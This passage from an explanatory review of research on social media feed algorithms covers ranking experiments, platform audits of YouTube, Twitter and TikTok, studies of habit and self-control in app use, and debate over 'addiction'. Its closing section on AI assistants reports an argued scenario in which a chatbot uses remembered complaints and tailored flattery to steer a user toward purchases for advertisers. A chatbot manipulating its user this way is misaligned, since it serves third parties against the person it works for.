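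Compared with balanced suggestions, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 points. If people had chosen at random, the difference would have been about 12 points, because more of the videos on offer came from one side.

Participants' opinions hardly changed in any of the four experiments, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, slanted suggestions made conservatives' answers 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and had an effect of 0.05 on moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment was meant to imitate the "rabbit holes" that critics of YouTube describe. It had people watch a fixed sequence of videos, which for some became steadily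 more extreme.

Videos can persuade people, since the assigned first video did affect moderates' opinions. Some of those effects were two or three times as large as the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably detect from the suggestions. Each person made at most four choices, so the slanted suggestions changed the side of only about a quarter to a half of one video per person on average. The algorithm could therefore influence opinion only through a small difference in what people watched. Over a year of daily viewing, that difference might add up, or people might get bored and look for something else. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on a small number of susceptible people.

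### Leaving the platform

In a more drastic experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook altogether for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who deactivated their accounts followed the news less closely and knew less about it. Their political views became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations on a combined index, and they reported slightly higher well-being.

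A larger study followed in 2020 as part of the Meta project, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some of them deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election. This time the effects on polarisation and turnout were close to zero. Deactivation slightly reduced political participation, mostly online. Facebook users who deactivated also reported somewhat fewer net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

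*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. Pooling its results with those of earlier studies, it estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations on average, a very small improvement. It also confirms that people who leave know less about the news.

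Gauthier and colleagues see the deactivation studies as support for their explanation, because people who leave a platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, while people who only switch off the algorithm still see them. The 2018 result and the possible shift in votes fit this explanation, but the lack of any effect on polarisation in 2020 fits less well. Deactivation removes messages from friends, local groups, event invitations and advertising as well as the ranked feed. The studies therefore measure the effect of the whole service and cannot show how much of it comes from the order of posts.

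### Which links the experiments measured

All of these experiments changed exposure, but they measured different things afterwards:

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | What researchers measured | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed replaced the algorithm | 3 months | Time spent (attention), political attitudes (belief), self-reported turnout (action) | About a fifth less time on Facebook; no significant change in attitudes or turnout |
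| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | Political attitudes and reported vote choice | Less than 0.12 s.d. on every main measure |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Policy priorities (salience), opinions (belief), accounts followed (action) | 0.12 s.d. more conservative attitudes |
| Same study | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Same | No significant change |
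| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | Feelings toward the other party | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation YouTube | Slanted instead of balanced suggestions | About 23 minutes | Videos chosen (action), policy attitudes (belief) | 6 to 12 points more like-minded videos; attitudes moved by 0.05 or less on a 0–1 scale |
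| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | Facebook account deactivated | 4 weeks | Political views, knowledge, well-being | Views 0.16 s.d. less polarised |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Facebook or Instagram account deactivated | 6 weeks | Attitudes, participation, turnout, reported vote choice | Slightly less participation; polarisation and turnout almost unchanged |

None of these experiments reported an effect on political intentions, such as a plan to vote, give money or join a campaign. The policy priorities in the X experiment come closest, but people can rank immigration as an important problem without intending to do anything about it. The 2018 deactivation study did ask about plans to use Facebook. After four weeks away from it, people said they intended to use it less in future, and several weeks later they reported doing so. The cause was the time away, not a change in how their feeds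 were ranked.

The only actions the experiments measured directly were on the platforms, where people followed accounts, chose videos or closed the app. The feed-ranking experiments used surveys to measure voting and found no significant effect. People often claim to have voted when they haven't, which makes small effects on turnout harder to detect. The X experiment found the clearest effect on opinions but reported no results on whether people voted differently, which would have been hard to measure because there was no national election that summer.

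Facebook has also affected voter turnout, using a more direct method than reranking feeds. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, it showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, with photographs of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Researchers checked public voting records for a sample of these users and for a randomly chosen group who saw no message. Those who saw the message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout, even though campaigns were already urging nearly everyone to vote.

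A message without the photographs made no measurable difference to voting in 2010. If people had simply forgotten that it was election day, a plain reminder should have led some of them to vote. The photographs seem to have mattered because they showed that particular friends had voted, which could have strengthened a weak intention to vote or created a new one. Nobody asked users whether they had already planned to vote, so the records don't show which happened.

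## Audits of what deployed systems promote

An audit studies the feed itself, whereas the experiments on live feeds changed what people saw and looked for effects on them. Researchers give a ranking system inputs they control or can observe, record what it shows, and infer what it favours. As *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains, this lets outsiders investigate algorithms whose code and data companies keep private.

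An audit measures exposure, the first link in the influence chain. If an audit finds twice as many angry posts in a ranked feed as in a chronological one, that doesn't show that anyone read the extra posts, came to agree with them or acted differently afterwards.

### Three ways to audit a feed

Many audits use automated test accounts, called "sock puppets", which watch, skip or like items according to a script. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes more than 12,000 YouTube sessions run this way during the 2022 French presidential campaign. In each, a bot opened the news section, watched a random video for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose the next four. The bot never clicked on anything else, so the later videos reflect what YouTube plays by default. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, note that this method needs no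 help from the platform and gives researchers full control over what the accounts do. But researchers have to guess how people behave, and a platform may detect the fake accounts and treat them differently.

Another method relies on real users, who donate their viewing histories or install a browser extension that records their feeds. In 2024, Karan Vombatkere and colleagues used the histories of 347 TikTok users to estimate that between a third and a half of the first thousand videos matched interests the users had already shown. Donated data show what people saw. But *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that such data can't show what the same person would have seen with a different history. If a donor's feed is full of football, that may be because she was looking for it.

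Researchers can also collect two feeds for the same person at the same moment, usually a ranked one and a chronological one. The person's politics, location and the day's news are the same for both, so the difference between the feeds comes from the ranking. This works best on platforms where people follow accounts, and less well on TikTok, where most videos come from accounts they don't follow.

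### What engagement ranking added to Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023 that used paired feeds. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

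The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
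| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies choose algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

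*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) had also found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. The last two rows of the table show that readers wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for politics, the amplification cannot be explained by readers preferring the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and having no way to ask for them.

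Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. Compared with the engagement-based feed, this one contained less anger, sadness and partisanship, and readers felt happier.

The new feed was less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed included fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the two parties were no better than with engagement ranking. When the researchers instead broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement,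 so a platform with thousands to choose from might get different results.

This audit recorded what people were shown and how they said they felt after each tweet, but not whether those feelings lasted. Removing ranking for three months had no detectable effect on polarisation among Facebook users. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### When people reply to what they dislike

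In a more recent audit of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why people's engagement differs from their stated wishes. They collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. (A different Epstein ran the search-engine experiments.) Participants reported their own values on a standard scale of 19 values, including tradition, caring and security, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

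Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But the algorithm tended to boost values the person cared less about, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

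People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and Democrats replied, on average, to posts that conflicted slightly with their values. Some of these people were presumably arguing. Because X's formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a like, someone who argues with posts she dislikes may receive more of them. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, because the researchers had only 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and about 7% of reactions were replies. They say an experiment still has to test it.

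### Does ranking favour one political side?

Twitter itself ran the largest study of political amplification. When the company introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) compares the reach of politicians' tweets in this group with their reach among users with ranked feeds. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it increased the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43%.

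Random assignment makes this strong evidence about Twitter at the time. The study did not establish why the right gained more, and the platform has since changed its owner and much of its ranking system. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews later audits, including one in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them.

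### YouTube's pull and the viewer's own choices

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" toward extreme videos. Some audits found that bots following its recommendations received politically slanted videos. But studies of real viewing histories found that people did not watch more radical videos over time, and that those who watched them also visited similar material elsewhere. Neither kind of study shows what the same person would have watched without the recommendations.

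Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real person, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules:

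- take the top recommendation beside the current video
- take a random one of the 30 recommendations beside it
- take a random one of the top 15 on the homepage.

On average, the three bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, the opposite of what would be expected if YouTube were pulling people toward the extremes. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

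In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a moderate viewer watches. After about 30 of these videos, the sidebar showed almost no far-right suggestions, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. The homepage also took longer to adjust when the far-right history was longer.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that stories of algorithmic manipulation are overstated. Their data cover only desktop computers, and YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, so the researchers can't say whether the earlier accusations were right.

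The study's conclusion also depends on what the bots represent. A bot that picks at random from 30 recommendations measures the average recommendation, but a viewer who wants something extreme needs only one such video among the 30. YouTube's recommendations could therefore lead the average viewer to less extreme videos and still help a determined viewer find the next extreme one. The real histories also included videos people had clicked on because YouTube recommended them, so some of what the study counts as preference may result from earlier recommendations.

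### How quickly TikTok narrows

TikTok's recommendations depend largely on how long people watch, so it is a good place to test what happens when a user lingers. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) found that the feed strongly reinforced bots' interests, typically within the first 200 videos, and that variety then declined gradually.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured this in the phone app and also tested whether users could reverse it. Their test accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied each account's feed history onto several new accounts, so that they could try different behaviour from the same starting point. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped the topic and others marked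 it "Not Interested". Finally, some of each went back to watching it:

| Topic | Share of feed with no interest shown | Share after showing interest | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced a topic's share of the feed while the accounts kept doing so. In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". TikTok puts that button in a menu most people have little reason to open. Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return a "relapse". The word suits someone trying to give up betting videos, but many users would want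 the feed to respond when they start watching recipes again.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three accounts in France with a stated age of 13, rewatching any video about sadness or mental health and skipping everything else. All three received sad videos within five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

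The organisation then ran an automated test with 12 accounts, using portions of one manual account's history. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the next recommendations. At 7.6%, they made up 16%. The history percentages understate the strength of the signal, because a video counted as watched only if the account had played it for at least about 1.75 times its length, and the researcher had skipped unrelated videos. Watching videos about self-harm also led to more of them, but the response was weaker.

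TikTok disputes findings like these. Responding to a European case about the same feed, the company said users have "direct and intuitive control" over the feed, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* by Dittmer (2026), who worked on Amnesty's research.

A feed can narrow without becoming more extreme. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts for about an hour a day, with a language model deciding which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark. When accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a divisive topic, about 70% of the videos in their feeds soon matched those interests, but almost all of the matching videos were about cooking.

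Other accounts had only a divisive topic as their starting interest, but they also watched any cooking video that appeared. Over 15 days, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 on theirs, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6, as cooking videos took over their feeds. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok limits the spread of topics prone to misinformation, since vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones.

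Four more accounts watched both left-wing and right-wing political videos in January 2026, and their feeds leaned increasingly left. Audits from 2024 had found that TikTok leaned right. The news at the time may explain the difference, so one month's tilt may not be a lasting property of the algorithm.

### Bots do not behave like people

Few people behave like a test account that watches every sad video twice and skips everything else for three hours. Amnesty International says that its manual tests do not fully represent real behaviour, and Kaplan and colleagues note that their accounts never replaced one interest with another, as a person might. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, adds that real adolescents have several interests at once and that platforms may treat new accounts differently from established ones. Each of these differences could make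 a test account's feed narrow faster than a person's. But real users also follow accounts, comment and share, which could make their feeds narrow faster.

Technical problems can also distort the results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reported difficulty reproducing earlier findings, partly because TikTok banned many of the accounts. It also found that TikTok's own records often omitted likes and follows made through the website, even for accounts that were not bots. Pecher and colleagues used the website, so TikTok may have learned mostly from their accounts' viewing time and missed some of the likes.

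*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits* proposes basing each test account on a real person's survey answers and running the same character under different conditions, so that the bot's oddities cancel out. This would make comparisons between conditions fairer. Amnesty's accounts show how TikTok responded to a child who lingered on sad videos, but finding out how many teenagers do this would still require data from real teenagers.

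### Where demand ends and supply begins

To separate what users want from what an algorithm adds, an auditor has to decide how to measure what they want. On Twitter, the conclusion depended on whether the measure was the accounts people followed, the tweets they reacted to or the tweets they said they wanted. If people wanted what they followed, the algorithm added anger they had not chosen. If they wanted what they reacted to, it gave them what they wanted, because it selected tweets for the reactions they would get. When users rated the tweets themselves, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than a chronological feed overall, but lower for political tweets.

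Far-right viewers on YouTube seem, on average, to have wanted more far-right videos than the site recommended. TikTok is harder to judge because a new user has followed no one and asked for nothing. TikTok alone chose the sad videos in the first five minutes of Amnesty's test, but those in the third hour appeared partly because the researcher had kept watching. A test account cannot show whether a child who kept watching would have wanted more of them.

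The boundary between what the algorithm adds and what the user chooses also moves over time. When Maya first sees a post by the campaigner against cycle lanes, an auditor would count it as the algorithm's addition, but once she follows him, the auditor would count his posts as her own choice.

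## Evidence on whether people use feeds as they intend

Audits and company viewing records cannot show whether someone meant to spend the evening watching bicycle videos. Researchers can ask people about their plans beforehand, or offer them a way to commit to a plan and see whether they take it. The best experiments have used the commitment method. They measure how long people spend on apps, but provide little evidence about which posts keep them there.

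### How scrolling could become a habit

Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the end, so a feed has no last page at which she might decide to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless she prevents it. A notification prompts her to open the app while she is doing something else. When she refreshes the feed, she sometimes finds a message from a friend and sometimes nothing of interest, so the rewards are variable, like those of a slot machine. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) discuss several of these features, along with personalised selection, as suspected causes of addictive use in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*

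Such features could lengthen a session and also make later ones more likely, by strengthening the habit of opening the app in familiar settings such as the morning bus. The evidence for these effects is uneven. Autoplay seems to prolong viewing, at least on Netflix. In an experiment with 76 American users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning it off shortened sessions and reduced daily viewing. Notifications may matter less than people suppose. Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou had 37 people wear small cameras and found that only about 11% of their phone use began with a notification. People started the rest themselves. They may have done so out of habit, prompted by boredom or a familiar setting, or simply because they wanted to look at their phones.

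The evidence that variable rewards sustain behavior comes largely from animals. In laboratory experiments since the 1950s, animals that received food after an unpredictable number of responses kept responding quickly and were slow to stop when the food ran out. Feeds differ from food dispensers in many ways, so these experiments make a similar effect in people plausible but don't show how large it is.

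### Paying people to use less

The most thorough test of whether people use these apps as they intend is a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who practises the piano every day may have formed a habit without having a self-control problem.

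The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which program was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. They call this social media use, although it includes everything people did in a browser.

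To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less, or 39%, than participants without the offer. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The researchers treat this persistence as habit, but note that learning or lapsed online friendships could also explain it.

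Participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. Anyone thinking ahead would have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier, but people barely did so. They still seem to have understood the habit, since they predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect.

### Letting people set their own limits

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a feature for setting a daily limit on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide before temptation arose. An app closed when it reached its limit, and most participants then had to wait two to 20 minutes for more time or could not get more at all.

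Although setting a limit was optional and unpaid, 89% of participants at some point set one strict enough to have reduced their earlier use. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. Access to the limit-setting feature cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

A limit that someone sets the day before is close to an intention in Bratman's sense, because she has settled how long to spend and made it hard for herself to reconsider. Many people wanted such limits, presumably because they expected to break their plans without them. They may even have underestimated the problem, since participants with neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted, although the researchers had just reminded them of their recent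 use.

But the experiment recorded time spent on apps, not the plans that the apps displaced. About half the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone, and nobody tracked whether the rest went to sleep, work or messages to friends. People who received the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mainly because they found it easier to concentrate. Neither the bonus nor the limits made people significantly happier or less anxious.

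### From 24 minutes to 48

The experiment is best known for the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure comes from a model, which Allcott and colleagues fitted to their results in three steps:

- The bonus made an hour of use cost $2.50 and cut use by 56 minutes a day. Each dollar per hour therefore cut it by about 22 minutes.
- In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The model assumes that limits remove temptation completely, so temptation must increase use as much as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour would.
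- The fading of the bonus's effect shows how far use feeds on itself. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on. These additions come to about 0.49 minutes in total.

Let E be the extra daily use that temptation causes once habits have had time to build up. Then:

E = 24.3 + 0.49 × E

This gives an E of about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

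Only about half of the 48-minute estimate is therefore an observed effect. The other half depends on the model's account of habit, which fits one of the study's own results badly. If habit amplifies temptation, the limits should have reduced use more and more as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point this out and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to the limits. The estimate could also be too low. Many participants could extend their limits, so some temptation probably remained, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave higher figures.

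In this model, predicted use would fall by 75 minutes a day without any habit formation. Some of that habit might come from people learning what they enjoy, which need not be a problem. Habit does harm when it builds on use that people would not have chosen.

In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song stress how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They value the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what those users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people may overuse social media and still be better off with it.

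The figures may well be out of date, because the experiment took place at the start of the pandemic and short videos have since become far more common in feeds. Its participants were adults with an average age of 34, while most of the public argument is about children. The surveys helped people set limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers think that merely offering the feature would have achieved less. Only about 5% of the people they first surveyed were already using an app to limit their phone use.

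In the policy paper, engaging features are those that people choosing in advance would want, and addictive features are those that people would prefer to do without but use when they are there. Both kinds lengthen sessions, much as in the model of a user with a deliberate and an impulsive self. To tell them apart, a researcher could let people decide the day before whether to have autoplay. The 2020 experiment could not test this distinction because its limits applied to whole apps, so its results don't show whether ranking, endless scrolling or messages from friends kept people longer than they had planned.

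### Staying because everyone else does

A person can also use an app for exactly as long as she plans and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram what it would take for them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks under three arrangements:

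| Arrangement | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Quit after the researchers have asked other participating students to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers told them that a computer might make some of them a real offer and that their answers would determine whether they took part. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at a university joined, and the Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%.

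The first row is the usual economic measure of a product's value to its users, and by that measure both platforms are valuable. The last row suggests that much of this value comes from not being left out. On the researchers' definitions, the average TikTok user who left while everyone else stayed would be $24 + $55 = $79 worse off than if nobody used TikTok. The researchers call this a "product market trap" because people join to avoid a loss that other people's use creates.

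About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that fear of missing out was the most common reason these users gave for staying. It was the main reason for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. By comparison, only 5% of people asked about map apps wanted a world without them.

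The estimated size of the trap depends on how researchers ask about it. In a plain survey question, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. The money-based answers put the two platforms in the opposite order, perhaps because going four weeks without an app differs from never having had it. The samples were also small (371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users) and selective, since only 57% and 46% of the users approached, respectively, were willing to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% wanted a world without the platform, a smaller share than among those who agreed.

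A student who stays on Instagram to avoid missing invitations has weighed her options and is doing what she intends, so she does not have a self-control problem. A time limit would not help her much, because she wants other people to leave as well.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" as economists do. The main American diagnostic manual for mental disorders recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction, and some psychologists think the word misleads people about themselves.

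Ian Anderson made this case in 2025 with Wendy Wood, one of the psychologists behind the research on habit and changing circumstances. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* summarises their evidence, two studies of 1,204 American adults. In the first study, they surveyed 380 Instagram users, according to Nautilus. Only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on the Bergen scale, a widely used questionnaire, but 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. People who felt more addicted also reported less control over their use and more failed attempts to change it.

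Those people might have felt addicted because they had tried to stop and failed, so in the second study the researchers had some participants spend about two minutes reading a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and then thinking about their "addictive" use of Instagram. Compared with people who answered the same questions without the warning, these participants felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut back.

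Mike Masnick discusses these findings in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026). He argues that most heavy users have a habit, and that habits call for different remedies from addictions, such as removing triggers or changing one's surroundings. A person who believes she is addicted may rely on willpower, fail, and conclude that she is helpless. Masnick also suggests that talk of addiction may be doing more harm than any social media product. The study does not support that claim. It found that a label can change how people feel about their use and what they remember of it, but it did not compare the label's harm with the harm of the products.

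The claim that users overestimate their addiction also depends on the Bergen scale correctly identifying who is addicted. Gunschera and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They tested TikTok users for three signs that researchers associate with established addictions: unusually strong motivation to get the reward, motivation that exceeds enjoyment, and persistence after the reward has lost its appeal. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in return for time on the app.

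In the first experiment, 95 young adults were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix. They wanted TikTok more than they liked it, but only because they liked it less than Netflix. The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not, and sometimes offered them a duller version of the app, without colour or sound. People who felt addicted were no more persistent with the dull version than the others. None of the three signs was related to scores on the Bergen scale, which may instead measure distress or a feeling of lost control.

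These results are evidence against treating heavy TikTok use as something like drug addiction, but they aren't conclusive. The statistical evidence for some of the null results was weak, and the researchers did not test other signs of addiction, such as reactions to cues. Netflix also recommends programmes and plays the next episode automatically, so it may share some of the features in question. On average, participants were as willing to work for the grey, silent TikTok as for the normal one, although they liked it much less, which looks rather like habit.

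### Why estimates of the problem differ

According to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026), an international commission reported in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in November 2026 that problematic internet use may affect more than 10% of the world's population. This is compatible with Anderson and Wood's 2% because the commission counted much more than feeds. InternetUA's *Інтернет-залежність стала глобальною загрозою* (2026) lists eight kinds of behaviour: gaming, gambling, shopping, pornography, social media use, cyberbullying, digital hoarding and compulsive searching for medical information.

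*Global action on problematic usage of the internet* (2025) cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found signs of internet addiction in about 7% of people, but *Global Burden Of Problematic Internet Use*, a review of earlier reviews, describes the worldwide figure as still unclear. The commission nevertheless considers the evidence good enough to justify regulating features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un* (2026).

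Even figures for phones and social media alone range from 2% to more than half, largely because researchers measure different things:

| Measurement | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Looking back, would she rather have used it less? | More than half of Allcott's participants said they had used their phones too much over the past three weeks |
| Wanting to use less | Does she want to change what she does from now on? | 23% of the same people were moderately or very interested in setting limits |
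| Habit | Does past use lead to more use, whether or not she minds? | About a third of the bonus's effect remained in the three weeks after the payments ended |
| Clinical addiction | Has she lost control, and does she carry on despite serious harm? | About 2% of Anderson and Wood's Instagram users had symptoms that put them at risk |

Habit, regret and collective traps can each occur without the others, so evidence of one is not evidence of the rest. Someone may open an app out of habit every morning and be glad of it. Maya may regret watching the bicycle video because she forgot to ask about dinner, but not want to use the app less in general. A student in a collective trap may wish Instagram gone and have no trouble putting it down. A remedy for one problem may also do nothing for another. Turning off notifications, for example, might weaken a habit, but it would not get a student's friends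 to leave Instagram.

What people say they want also depends on when and how they are asked. At the start of Allcott's experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants showed much interest in limiting their use. After the researchers gave some participants a working tool and showed them how to use it, nearly nine in ten of that group set limits that would have reduced their earlier use.

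## AI assistants and chatbots as guides to attention

A daily limit on an app records how long Maya wants to spend there, but not what she wants to do. If she asks an AI assistant for a cheaper way to get to work, she tells it her goal, her budget and probably her reasons. A feed's algorithm can only infer these from what she watches.

The assistant also shortens the list of options. Expedia's customers were less likely to click on a hotel in 21st place, but they could still scroll down to it. If an assistant recommends one folding bicycle, Maya may never learn which others it left out. A chatbot also writes a new reply to her and can respond to her objections, while a feed has to choose from existing posts.

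A single good answer from an assistant may benefit the user because it saves her attention, which is what Simon wanted from an information system. But she also depends more on whoever sets the assistant's objective, and she sees fewer alternatives to compare the answer with.

### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at Cambridge, argued in December 2024 that companies could turn people's plans into a commodity. Conversable Economist's *Will AI bring an intention economy* (2025) quotes their main example. Advertisers now buy attention immediately, through an auction as a page loads, or in advance, by booking next month's billboard. In an "intention economy" they would also bid on what a person might do later. A chatbot that remembered a user's complaint about overwork could offer to book a film she had once discussed with it, in wording that suited her age, politics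 and taste for flattery.

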